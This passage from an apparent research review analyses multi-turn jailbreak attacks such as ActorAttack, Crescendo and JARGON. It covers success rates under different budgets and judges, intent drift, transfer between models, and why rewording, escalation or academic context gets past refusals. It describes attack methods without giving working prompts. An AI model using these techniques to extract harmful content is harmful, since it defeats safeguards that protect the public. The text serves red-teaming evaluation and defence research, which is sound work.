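The drafts that GPT-4o wrote without interacting with the victim model succeeded on 54.5% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 75.0% against Llama 3 70B. The three models come from different developers, so GPT-4o's knowledge of the forbidden subjects must have been largely common to all of them. Ren and colleagues likewise describe the draft-only attack as a way to find common weaknesses.

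Other researchers have found that jailbreaks in general carry over between similar models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested a fixed set of jailbreaks on all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models. Every pair of highly similar models shared their strong jailbreaks, as did some dissimilar pairs.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's weakness to jailbreaks is specific to that model. They took one-billion-parameter models pre-trained on 25 different datasets, with three runs per dataset. Runs on the same dataset differed only in the random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of the training text. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. They then recorded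 how often each of the resulting 150 models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and correlated the results between models.

| What two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Even models trained on different data and in different runs mostly broke on the same prompts. Chang and colleagues found that the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model broke another model, trained on the same data in a different run, only about 7% less often. An attack that uses one model to attack another needs this kind of overlap. However, all the models had the same safety training, so models from different companies may have less in common.

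The rest of the pattern is specific to each run. The most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the same in only 27% of cases after a new pre-training run, compared with 67% when only the safety training was repeated. A random sample of 50 prompts was enough to identify, with 98% accuracy, which of the 75 runs a model came from. A model therefore has weaknesses of its own that it could in principle know about, and an outsider with the same training data wouldn't automatically share them.

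This suggests a cleaner test of self-knowledge than any in Ren and colleagues' paper. A researcher could take two models that differ only in the random seed of their pre-training and have each write attacks on both. The two would have nearly the same general knowledge and skill as attackers, so if a model attacked itself more successfully than it attacked the other, the advantage would have to come from something particular to that model. Models of one billion parameters are probably too weak to write good attacks, and training a larger pair from scratch would be expensive. ActorAttack might also be a poor method for the test, because GPT-4o's drafts worked on other models by using associations common to all of them.

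## Independent re-tests with equal budgets and stricter judges

Ren and colleagues reported that ActorAttack succeeded on 84.5% of requests against GPT-4o. In later tests by other researchers, the figure for the same model ranged from 5.1% to 99.4%. Both extremes come from *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which scored the same conversations with different judges. *MT-JailBench* makes the most careful comparison, because it measures the effects of the judge and the number of attempts separately.

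### Five attacks under the same limits

MT-JailBench tested five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests: ActorAttack, Crescendo, Chain of Attack, X-Teaming and Foot-in-the-Door, which starts with a harmless request and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the questions for all five attacks, and GPT-4o was the judge.

They first allowed each attack up to 50 interactions per request, where an interaction is one question and the victim's reply. ActorAttack could use up to five actors, two more than Ren and colleagues' default. They then limited each attack to ten interactions and didn't let it restart after a failed conversation, so ActorAttack had only one actor.

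They also scored the generous and limited runs in two ways. The first used each attack's own judge, which for ActorAttack used a five-point scale and counted only the top score as success. The second required three judges to agree: the five-point judge and two yes-or-no judges taken from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door.

| Victim | ActorAttack: generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges | Crescendo: limited budget, three judges |
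|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 59.8% | 23.9% | 37.1% | 17.6% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.2% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 18.9% | 45.9% |

With both controls in place, ActorAttack came fourth of the five attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-5, and last on the two Llama models. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, it had beaten Crescendo by about 30 points.

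### The effect of the budget

The limited budget cut ActorAttack's success rate by more than half on every victim model. No other attack lost half of its successes on any of them, and Crescendo's rate changed by no more than 5 points.

Fifty interactions spread over five actors gives each actor ten, the same as the limited budget. The two settings therefore roughly compare ASR@5 with ASR@1 for the same attack. If all requests were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, a success rate of 30.8% with one actor would rise to 84% with five. The measured rate was 64.8%, so extra actors helped considerably, but some requests evidently fail with one actor after another.

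### The effect of the judge

Requiring three judges to agree lowered ActorAttack's success rate on GPT-4o from 64.8% to 43.4%, even with the generous budget. Foot-in-the-Door's rate fell much further, from 86.8% to 17.6%, largely because its own judge readily counts its attempts as successes. All three judges run on GPT-4o, so these gaps come from differences in the judges' instructions.

ActorAttack, Crescendo and X-Teaming all use the five-point judge, so their losses are easier to compare. On GPT-4o, the two extra judges rejected 33% of ActorAttack's successes, against 13% of Crescendo's and 17% of X-Teaming's. The gap was wider on the Llama models, but on GPT-5 X-Teaming lost a larger share than ActorAttack. It is a little surprising that so many of ActorAttack's top-scoring replies were rejected, because the extra judges, which answer yes or no, are generally more lenient than the five-point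 one.

Judging errors could explain some of this. The attack stops at the first reply that scores a 5, so each extra conversation adds another chance of a mistaken 5. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of failed replies, five conversations produce at least one false success about 23% of the time. But even with only one actor, the extra judges rejected 37% of ActorAttack's successes on GPT-4o. Many of the replies probably contain plenty of detail about the forbidden subject without fulfilling the original request.

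### What a ban on restarts measures

A defender of ActorAttack could fairly object that the limited setting removes the method's main strength, the ability to drop an actor that isn't working and try another. Real attackers can start as many conversations as they like. On this view, the low figures measure how efficiently the attack searches for a weakness and don't show that the weakness is absent.

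The GPT-5 results support this. With restarts allowed, ActorAttack succeeded more often than Crescendo, by 35.2% to 24.1% with the attacks' own judge and by 25.8% to 19.0% with three judges. With only 159 requests, the second gap could be due to chance. Still, for a developer who wants to know whether GPT-5 is safe from this attack, the 25.8% is more relevant than the 10.7%.

The limited setting is only one way to equalise budgets. Without retries, ActorAttack could use ten interactions for two five-question conversations about different actors. A fairer test of efficiency would give each attack ten interactions without restricting how they are used. Using Qwen2.5-32B as the attacker may have further disadvantaged ActorAttack, because its attacker has to know enough about the subject to plan the conversation in advance, whereas a Crescendo attacker can build on what the victim writes.

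The objection assumes that a new actor helps more than simply trying again. MT-JailBench tested a similar assumption about X-Teaming, which restarts with a new persona and plan. It compared X-Teaming with repeated runs of Crescendo's question-writing method, which uses the same strategy every time and varies only through random word choice. Over 15 runs, the two reached similar success rates, though Crescendo's method did so sooner. X-Teaming's opening questions were somewhat more varied, but the difference nearly disappeared over whole conversations. Nobody has run this comparison with ActorAttack's actors, but if the result holds for them, most of the benefit of using five actors comes from making five attempts.

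Feng and colleagues also measured how much the questions varied by averaging the distance between embeddings of different attacks on the same request. ActorAttack scored 0.288, well below X-Teaming's 0.466, although Ren and colleagues had found ActorAttack more diverse than Crescendo.

To see which part of an attack matters most, the MT-JailBench researchers started with Crescendo and replaced one component at a time with its counterpart from another attack. Success against GPT-4o fell substantially when they replaced the way Crescendo writes questions, whichever attack the replacement came from. Changing how it revises questions or decides when to retry had smaller effects. The researchers suggest that attacks do better when they write each question in response to the victim's last reply, as Crescendo and X-Teaming do. If they are right, ActorAttack's self-talk is one reason its individual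 conversations fail so often.

### The claim to need fewer queries

Ren and colleagues found that ActorAttack used fewer queries on average than Crescendo. But *MT-JailBench*, which capped attacks at ten interactions and used its own judge, found that Crescendo succeeded on 79.3% of requests against GPT-4o and ActorAttack on 30.8%. An attack's average can be low because it finishes quickly on easy requests or because its rules make it stop early on hard ones, so a red team can't use the average to predict how many successes a fixed budget will produce.

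ActorAttack is cheap per attempt. Feng and colleagues needed 1 minute 40 seconds to run it on 159 HarmBench requests, compared with about 6 minutes for Crescendo, which has to wait for the victim's replies. But more of the attempts fail. Dividing these times by the number of successes against GPT-4.1-mini gives roughly five seconds per success for both attacks. (This is only a rough guide, because the researchers sent many calls in parallel and used a larger attacker model for ActorAttack.)

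### Intent drift

A conversation can also fail without any refusal. Suppose a customer wants the bookshop's assistant to reveal the killer in *The Heron Lamp* and starts by asking about the stage version. The assistant describes the company, then the performer who plays two parts, then the critics' response. The customer finally asks how the production influenced later stage mysteries. The assistant answers every question helpfully and in detail but never identifies the killer. This is an example of intent drift, in which the conversation moves away from the original request and the final answer no longer fulfils it.

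Feng and colleagues observed this in ActorAttack. In one case, the harmful request concerned identity theft, but the attacker's last question was about how a famous fraudster's methods had influenced modern security. A victim model has no reason to refuse that question, and answering it does no harm.

They gave each attack one attempt per request and scored only the reply to the last question. GPT-4o wrote ActorAttack's questions, with the optional revision switched off. They then scored the replies of several victims, including GPT-4o, with four judges:

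- The most lenient looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts any reply without one as a success. It passed 99.4% of GPT-4o's replies.
- Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, passed 53.8% as unsafe.
- HarmBench's own classifier, which asks whether the reply carries out the harmful request, passed 9.0%.
- A judge based on GPT-4o-mini, with similar but stricter instructions, passed 5.1%.

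When the researchers sent the harmful requests directly to GPT-4o, the last two judges each counted 10.1% as successful. ActorAttack did no better than these direct requests according to those judges. Crescendo's success rate also fell under the stricter judges, but it still reached 45.9% and 32.1%, so stricter judging alone can't explain ActorAttack's result.

Feng and colleagues give several reasons why their success rates for ActorAttack and X-Teaming are lower than those in the original papers. One is that Ren and colleagues' figures are in effect ASR@3, which counts a request as a success if any of three attempts works. But if the three attempts at each request are independent, Ren and colleagues' 80.5% without revision implies a single-attempt rate of at least 42%, so something else must explain the rest of the drop to 9.0%.

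The stricter judge is another reason for ActorAttack's lower score. Feng and colleagues' own attack, also called SEMA, scored 96.0% with the GPT-based judge that the earlier papers used and roughly 80% with the strictest of the four. Their training rewards SEMA for keeping to the original request, so the drop of about 16 points gives a rough idea of how much a stricter judge lowers the score of an attack that drifts little. A similar drop would still leave ActorAttack well above 9.0%, so drift is a plausible cause of much of the remaining gap.

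Feng and colleagues also argue that attacks that use a judge at every turn can score well with the judge without fulfilling the request. When they re-scored X-Teaming's successes with the same judge, 15.1% became failures, even though they had set the judge's temperature to 0. The same kind of error can inflate ActorAttack's success rate, but it has fewer chances to, because the judge scores only the last reply of each conversation.

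An experiment with SEMA shows how far drift can go if nothing checks for it. The researchers rewarded one version of the attacker only for avoiding refusals, and it learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms. The victim models never refused, but the strictest judge found no successes.

ActorAttack has no equivalent reward to exploit, but its procedure doesn't check that the last question still matches the original request. A cooperative answer to the wrong question doesn't trigger a revision either.

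Attacks that succeeded on one model often worked on another. Feng and colleagues took the ActorAttack conversations that had succeeded against the small model Qwen2.5-3B on AdvBench and sent the same questions to GPT-4.1-mini. These questions succeeded 71.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for ActorAttack's questions overall. Some requests may just be easy on every model, but the result fits Ren and colleagues' view that the attack finds weaknesses that models share, even if it finds fewer than their reported success rates suggest.

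### A less pessimistic result

Tests with the same classifier can still give different results. On gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Feng and colleagues measured a single-attempt rate of 14.1% for ActorAttack on HarmBench. *Not All Turns Matter* reports 40.9% for the same model, benchmark and classifier. It also reports a higher average rate for ActorAttack (36.6%) than for Crescendo (28.7%) across three victims and three sets of requests, although Crescendo did better on one victim.

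In *Not All Turns Matter*, ActorAttack could revise its questions, but revision added less than 10 points on average in Ren and colleagues' tests, and the gap here is nearly 27 points. Reply length may also matter, because Feng and colleagues limited gpt-oss-20b to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply, including its reasoning, and some answers may have ended before the harmful part. *Not All Turns Matter* shares a co-author, Dongrui Liu, with Ren and colleagues' paper, so it isn't a fully independent re-test. That doesn't make its figure wrong, since researchers who know a method well may run it better.

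### Other requests and weaker attackers

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ActorAttack on a broader set of harmful requests they gathered from 14 existing datasets. With one attempt per request, ActorAttack succeeded 38.0% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 49.9% for X-Teaming and 71.0% for the researchers' own collection of attacks.

The 38.0% is more than three times the 11.5% that Feng and colleagues measured on the same victim with HarmBench's requests and classifier. The requests differ, but the judge probably explains much of the gap. Song and colleagues used Llama Guard, and by their definition the judge receives the attack conversation and the reply but not the original request, so it can't detect that a conversation has drifted from one harmful topic to a milder one. Qwen3Guard, the comparable judge in Feng and colleagues' tests, gave 53.8% on GPT-4.1-mini.

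Song and colleagues compared Llama Guard's verdicts with human judgments on a sample of their own attacks. On replies from GPT-4.1-mini, the two agreed 79.2% of the time, and Llama Guard never called a harmless reply unsafe. But the second result rests on few cases, because the published statistics imply that people judged only about 7% of those replies harmless. Llama Guard flagged as unsafe 60% of the harmless replies from a small DeepSeek model.

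Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, compared several attacks using weaker attacker models, Mistral Small and Mistral Large from early 2024. They used 90 HarmBench requests and allowed at most 20 queries per run. With Mistral Large as the attacker, ActorAttack succeeded against GPT-4o on 7.8% of requests in a single run and on 13.3% in at least one of five runs. With Mistral Small, the rates were 6.7% and 12.2%.

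These low rates don't seem to be due to weak attacker models. Panfilov and colleagues found that success drops when the target is more capable than the attacker, but here Mistral Large did hardly better than Mistral Small. Older attacks in general seem to do poorly in this set-up, since Crescendo also did far worse than in *MT-JailBench*. With Mistral Large as the attacker, it succeeded against GPT-4o on only 6.7% of requests in five runs. The researchers used a different judge and cut off the victim's replies at 512 tokens, or about 400 words, which may have left some answers incomplete.

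Novikova and colleagues' new attack reached a 42.2% success rate in five runs under the same limits, which shows that success was possible. However, it has an advantage because it uses scores from the same judge that decides the final result. Its main idea is to remove failed questions from the victim's view while the attacker keeps a record of why they failed. Without that record, the average success rate fell from 51.1% to 36.1% in a smaller test with the same query limit. Success can therefore depend on the attacker's use of information about its failures as well as on the number of attempts.

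The five-run figures are also relevant to the defence that ActorAttack succeeds by switching actors. If the runs were independent and the requests equally difficult, a rate of 7.8% per run would rise to 33% over five. The actual rate was 13.3%, so ActorAttack kept succeeding on mostly the same few requests. Each run used a different random seed, so the attacker could have chosen a new actor every time. Restarting evidently helped much more in MT-JailBench, where using five actors more than doubled the success rate.

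The table collects the results for GPT-4o on HarmBench requests.

| Test | Attacker model | Attempts | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | GPT-4o | Up to three actors, with revision | Top score from GPT-4o | 84.5% |
| *MT-JailBench* | Qwen2.5-32B | Up to five actors, 50 interactions | Top score from GPT-4o | 64.8% |
| | | | Agreement of three judges | 43.4% |
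| | | One actor, ten interactions | Top score from GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| | | | Agreement of three judges | 19.5% |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-4o | One, without revision | No refusal phrase | 99.4% |
| | | | Unsafe according to Qwen3Guard | 53.8% |
| | | | HarmBench classifier | 9.0% |
| | | | Stricter judge based on GPT-4o-mini | 5.1% |
| Novikova and colleagues | Mistral Large | One run of up to 20 queries | CompassJudger, an open judge model | 7.8% |
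| | | Five runs | CompassJudger | 13.3% |

No single row is the true success rate. The 43.4% figure, which allows restarts but requires the judges to agree, is probably the most informative for a developer worried about persistent attackers. The 19.5% figure is more useful for comparing ActorAttack with other methods. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even GPT-5 is now more than a year old.

### Whether a "successful" answer is correct and usable

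Even a strict judge may count a factually wrong answer as a successful attack. Suppose the bookshop's assistant names the detective as the killer and invents a convincing motive. The assistant has failed to follow the shop's instruction, and a judge without information about the book could well give the answer a 5, even though the customer has learned nothing true about the ending.

The judges in these tests have different instructions about accuracy. Feng and colleagues' strictest judge accepts code with errors if the victim clearly tried to do what the request asked. One of the MT-JailBench judges considers accuracy, and Novikova and colleagues' judge considers correctness and usefulness. But these judges see only the request and the reply, with no reference answer and no way to test whether instructions would work. They have to rely on their existing knowledge of the subject, which may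 be no better than the victim's.

Novikova and colleagues' judge also gives each reply a risk score from 0 to 100, and it counted one reply with a score of only 35 as a success. A yes-or-no result can therefore group a partial or barely harmful answer with a complete set of instructions.

ActorAttack seems particularly prone to this problem, because a cooperative victim model may build on an actor the attacker invented. How often this happens is unknown, because none of these re-tests included a fact-check of the answers.

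How much such errors matter depends on the purpose of the test. A red team that wants to know whether a model refuses can count a wrong answer as a failure of safety training, since the model was willing to help and might be right next time. Someone estimating the danger to the public needs to know how many answers would work. A success rate may overstate that number, but it can also understate it when judges miss harmful replies, as Llama Guard did with GPT-4.1-mini, or when a length limit cuts off an answer that would have worked.

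Researchers could measure correctness without producing anything dangerous. They could instruct a model to withhold harmless facts, like the ending of a novel, then run ActorAttack and check the replies against the known answers. For dangerous subjects, specialists could grade a sample of the replies that the judges had passed.

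## Experiments on why harmless-looking questions get through

Ren and colleagues attribute ActorAttack's success to a gap in safety training. The training mostly covers requests that state the harm openly, rather than questions that use links the model learned in pre-training between harmful subjects and ordinary people, things and events. The low scores that safety classifiers gave ActorAttack's questions are consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

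Suppose the bookshop trains its assistant to refuse many versions of "Who did it?", and a customer still learns the ending of *The Heron Lamp* by asking about the stage cast. There are several possible explanations, which make different predictions. The training may not have covered questions like that. The customer may just have tried often enough, or the long conversation may have weakened the effect of the training. The assistant may also have already described the doubled parts and continued from that answer.

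| Explanation | What should raise the success rate |
|---|---|
| A gap in safety training | Questions that look unlike openly harmful requests, even in a single message |
| More attempts | More tries, even with the same wording |
| Longer context | More text before the request, whatever it is about |
| The victim's own answers | Earlier replies that lead towards the request |

A harmless-looking question may also get through because it really is less harmful. In that case the model is right to answer, and the judge makes a mistake by counting the answer as a successful attack.

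### Rewording a request in a single message

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request also refuse natural questions about the same topic. They took 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public set that partly overlaps with AdvBench and HarmBench. A model without safety training wrote answers to each request, and GPT-4o then wrote questions that would lead to those answers, about 1,000 per request. The researchers never asked GPT-4o to write a jailbreak, and they sent each question to the tested model on its own.

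GPT-4o, the target model, refused all 100 original requests, but for 89 of them, at least one of the 1,000 related questions drew out a harmful answer. On average, only 36 of the 1,000 questions (3.6%) succeeded. Addepalli's (2025) talk on this work, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, put the share of requests with at least one success above 90%. The summary published with the talk wrongly describes this figure as the share of reworded requests that GPT-4o complied with.

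Asking related questions achieved far more than repeating the original request, even after allowing for the number of tries. When Addepalli and colleagues sent GPT-4o each of the 100 original requests 100 times, with some randomness in its replies, only three requests ever succeeded. They also tried 1,000 related questions per request, and for 68 requests at least ten of those questions worked. A random 100 of the 1,000 would include at least one of ten successes about 65% of the time. Roughly, then, 100 related questions should have been enough for at least 44 of the requests.

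Plain paraphrases of the original requests also worked, though less well. On GPT-4o, at least one of 1,000 paraphrases succeeded for 67 of the 100 requests, with an average of 22 successes per request.

Differences between the victim models give the training-gap explanation some further support. GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 72B refused every original request, and the related questions succeeded more often on them than the paraphrases did. GPT-3.5 and two models from Mistral answered between 11% and 35% of the originals, and the paraphrases succeeded two to four times as often on them as the related questions did. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the developers of the first three models had trained them on many of these requests, though only the developers know whether they did. If so, moving further from the original wording helped only on the models that had this training.

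Two features of the design weaken the result. The judge compared each answer with the reworded question instead of the original request, so a milder question with a mildly harmful answer could count as a success. The questions also contained details from the harmful answers, and those details alone may have led the victim model to answer harmfully.

GPT-4o wrote the questions, so testing them on GPT-4o was partly a self-attack. The same questions succeeded for 89 requests on GPT-4o, 91 on Gemma and 89 on Qwen. As with ActorAttack's drafts, the results show no sign that GPT-4o was better at finding its own weaknesses than those of other models.

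### Newer tests of wording

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, avoided the problem of repeated attempts by sending the victim model only one message per request. They had a language model rewrite each harmful request to remove openly sensitive language while keeping the aim and the relevant details. Across ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the average success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench.

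The rise took only one message and one try, so neither extra attempts nor a conversation can explain it. It is therefore the clearest evidence that models' refusals depend heavily on how a request looks. The rewriting also moved some requests from real settings into invented ones, so vocabulary alone may not be responsible. The judge counted an answer only if it was both unsafe and practical, which should exclude some of the milder answers.

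Golchin and Wetter also found that the standard test requests are repetitive. At one similarity threshold, only about 11% of the 520 requests in AdvBench were unlike all the others, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. A model trained on requests like these could do well by learning to refuse a few phrases. Developers' own training data may be more varied.

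*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its benchmark has 115 sets of requests, each containing a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. Because the task stays the same within a set, differences in a model's behaviour are less likely to come from the subject or the difficulty.

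Across 20 models, small changes in the wording of an ambiguous request often changed whether the answer was safe. This fits the training-gap explanation but is weak evidence for it, because some requests will fall close to any boundary between safe and unsafe, and even a well-trained model could be unstable there.

Models stayed safe on all three versions most often when the task was to provide a plan or procedure, and much less often when it was to explain something or diagnose a problem. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that explanations can reveal useful mechanisms or weak points without looking like instructions. They also found that answers that discussed a risky topic only in general terms were often unsafe. Questions about a person, book or organisation usually ask for explanations, which may partly explain why ActorAttack's questions get through. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the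 judge and one of the victim models, and the results depend on what it labels unsafe.

### Specialist material before the request

Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Gray Zone*, tested whether specialist material makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests. They chose eight such requests on different subjects and a research paper from the field of each. Every conversation started with a paper's abstract and a short discussion of it, then ended with one of the requests. They tried each request with papers from other fields as well as its own. They tested Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to score the harm in the replies from 0 to 1.

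Papers from the matching field generally led to more harmful replies. For one biology request, scores with a matching paper ranged from 0.78 to 0.96 across the three models.

The mismatched papers are a useful control because those conversations had the same format and probably a similar length. Neither longer context nor conversation in general can explain the difference, which must come from how closely the paper and the request were related. The training-gap account predicts this difference if models have learned to treat expert discussion of a field as ordinary. But there were only eight requests, and there were exceptions to the pattern. A matching paper may also raise an answer's score by supplying technical terms that make the answer more detailed, without making a refusal less likely.

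A single paper about jailbreaks worked about as well for all eight requests as the matching papers did, and sometimes better. Hung and colleagues attribute this to safety researchers discussing every kind of harm, which makes such a paper related to every request. But the models may instead have taken the user for a professional with a good reason to ask. In that case, the paper would work more like a claimed identity than like ActorAttack's chain of related subjects.

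Hung and colleagues then built an automated attack, JARGON, around safety-research papers. On 100 requests from JailbreakBench, it succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 100% against six other models, including Claude Opus 4.5. X-Teaming, the best of the older attacks they tested, reached 59% on GPT-5.2 and 22% on Claude Opus 4.5.

JARGON allows up to six conversations per request, typically with two attacking turns in each. At each of these turns, it sends eight versions of the question and keeps the most harmful reply, which gives it up to 96 chances per request. With one version per turn, the success rate fell from 93% to 54% on GPT-5.2 and from 100% to 79% on Llama 4 Scout, but stayed at 100% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extra attempts therefore explain much of the result on GPT-5.2, but not all of it, since the eight versions also differed in wording and scenario.

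Hung and colleagues checked the effect of context length in two ways, and the results differed. In one check, they gave three models an abstract, an abstract with the methods section, or a full paper. Attacks succeeded with all three amounts of text, but the longer material produced more harmful answers. The cause could be the length itself or the extra specialist content in a longer paper. Testing an equally long text on an unrelated subject would have helped to separate the two.

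In the other check, they measured how much attention a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave to the sensitive words in 20 requests. Attention is how a model weighs earlier parts of a text as it processes the next part. Attention to the sensitive words stayed high when a plain request followed a long academic discussion and dropped when the request was reworded to fit the discussion. Hung and colleagues conclude that length alone doesn't explain the attack. That is plausible, but attention is an indirect measure and doesn't show whether the model would have refused.

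They also compared Qwen3-8B's internal states for different kinds of message. The attack questions fell between harmless and openly harmful requests, much like the disguised jailbreaks that Ding and colleagues studied. Attacks closer to the region where the model refuses drew more harmful answers. An attacker may therefore face a trade-off, because a question that looks completely harmless tends to get a harmless answer. That would help explain why ActorAttack's conversations so often drift from the original request.

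### The order, number and length of the questions

Li and colleagues compared the effects of order, context length and number of queries more directly, using two multi-turn attacks other than ActorAttack. In the first experiment, they tried each of 100 JailbreakBench requests in three ways: sending it once, retrying it with slight rewording after each refusal, and using Foot-in-the-Door to build up to it from safe questions. The last two methods were both limited to ten turns.

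| Victim | One direct request | Retries | Gradual build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Retrying added at most 6 percentage points, while building up added at least 39. This is strong evidence against the view that a multi-turn attack works only because it sends more messages. But each retry followed a refusal in the same conversation, and a model that has just refused may refuse again to stay consistent. Retrying in fresh conversations might have worked better. Addepalli and colleagues' paraphrases didn't follow earlier refusals, and they eventually succeeded for 67% of the same requests on GPT-4o, although that took up to 1,000 tries.

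In the second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and varied the questions that came before the harmful request. They ordered the questions from mild to malicious, repeated only mild ones, or used a random order, relying on a public dataset that rates how malicious each question is. They tested seven older open models with 50 final requests from AdvBench.

Success rates averaged 89% for the rising order, 77% for repeated mild questions and 60% for the random order. The rising order tied with repetition on both Vicuna models and with the random order on Mistral, although Li and colleagues report that it did best on every model. Only on Llama 3 did it far outperform both alternatives, with 82% against 46% and 48%. Most of the attack's success didn't depend on escalation, since mild questions alone averaged 77%.

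A bad order can still make an attack much less successful. On the two Vicuna models, the random order succeeded only 24% and 28% of the time, while the other orders succeeded at least 96% of the time. Smaller differences are hard to interpret, because two tests of nearly the same schedule differed by 22 points on ChatGLM and 14 on Llama 3. The rising order in the main experiment succeeded 74% of the time on ChatGLM and 82% on Llama 3, while an evenly rising order in a follow-up experiment succeeded 96% and 68% of the time.

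Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that organisation contributes something beyond the amount of context, but their results do less to explain why. They describe the earlier questions as randomly sampled, so any benefit from the rising order seems to come from gradual escalation, not from the links between subjects that ActorAttack uses. Their test of ActorAttack itself, in which success fell sharply without the planned chain of steps, is more relevant. But without a plan, the last question may miss the forbidden subject, and the attack would then fail even if the victim model was no more likely to refuse.

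### The same questions in one message

If conversation itself makes a model more compliant, the same content should succeed less often in a single message than across several. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* with harmful requests written in a simple code. They sent each request and its decoding instructions either in one message or split over several, and labelled 382 cases from eight models by hand.

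Attacks sent as a single message succeeded 21.0% of the time, and those split across several messages succeeded 24.1% of the time. With one run per prompt, a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider when Gibbs and colleagues counted only cases where the model understood the request, with success rates of 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for split ones. The effect also varied between models. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split and 8.3% worked only as a single message, while on GPT-3.5 no attack worked only when split.

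Most of the split messages contained one small piece of the decoding instructions, and the victim had nothing of substance to say in reply. The experiment shows that splitting a message has at most a modest effect on average, but it doesn't test what happens when the victim's replies build towards the harmful answer.

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took real multi-turn attacks and merged the user's messages from each into a single message, trying three formats. One of their test sets contains 600 conversations that they credit to Ren and colleagues' work on ActorAttack.

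| Victim | Original conversation | Merged message, range over three formats | Best of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 67.8–76.8% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.8% | 63.8–71.7% | 92.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2% | 80.2–82.3% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.0% | 74.2–78.2% | 95.7% |

Ha and colleagues emphasise the last column, which gives the merged attack three chances and the original only one. It is fairer to compare the formats individually with the original conversations, and their success rate was on average about 6 percentage points higher. In a second test, which used 537 attacks written by people, the average gain was only about 2 points, and every format did worse than the original on Llama 3.

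The scoring may also favour the merged messages. The judge saw only the last reply in each original conversation, but a merged message gets one long reply to all the questions, which gives the judge more text in which to find harm. The unusual formats may have helped too, because they also make a request look unlike those in safety training.

Even if the true gain is zero, the result counts against any explanation of ActorAttack's success that depends on a multi-turn conversation. The merged messages were less than a sixth as long as the full conversations, so a long context wasn't necessary. The questions also worked about as well when the victim could read them all at once, although ActorAttack is supposed to benefit from spreading its aim over several messages. The content of the questions seems to matter more than their delivery over several turns, as the training-gap explanation predicts.

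### The victim's own answers

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the victim model's own earlier answers. Merging the messages into one doesn't remove that effect, because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, and each part depends on what it has already written. When the bookshop's assistant gets five questions in one message and answers them in order, it still writes its answer about the doubled parts before the one about the last act. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that models give extra weight to their own text, and this could apply to both formats.

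Addepalli and colleagues' questions and Golchin and Wetter's rewritten requests succeeded with no earlier answers, so a model can give harmful content without being led to it by its own previous replies. But those requests asked for the content in the first message. ActorAttack's last question may depend on the earlier conversation, and the victim model might refuse or misunderstand it if it were asked alone.

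The victim's replies could also help by giving the attacker information. In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared versions of X-Teaming that had the same turn limit but chose their plans differently. On GPT-4o, a single fixed plan succeeded 54% of the time, while an attacker model that reasoned about the whole conversation reached 82%. But information from replies can't be the main reason for ActorAttack's success, since most of that success came from questions GPT-4o wrote before it had seen any replies.

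A researcher could test whether the earlier conversation affects the victim model by asking the last ActorAttack question in three ways: after the earlier questions and the victim's real replies, after the same questions with neutral replies of the same length, and on its own. If the last question worked equally well in all three, neither the length of the conversation nor the earlier answers would matter. If it worked only after the real replies, those replies would be leading the victim to comply.

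The training gap is the explanation with the most evidence, but that evidence comes from changing the requests, not the models' training. A direct test would train two copies of one pre-trained model on the same number of examples. The first copy would learn to refuse only openly harmful requests, while the second copy's examples would include some indirect questions that lead to the same harmful content. If the explanation is right, ActorAttack should succeed less often on the second copy, even with new subjects and actors.

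## Defences in experiments and in deployed systems

Ren and colleagues came close to such a test when they trained Llama 3 8B on conversations that ActorAttack produced. They also tried two defences that change only the prompt. The table gives ActorAttack's success rate under each.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
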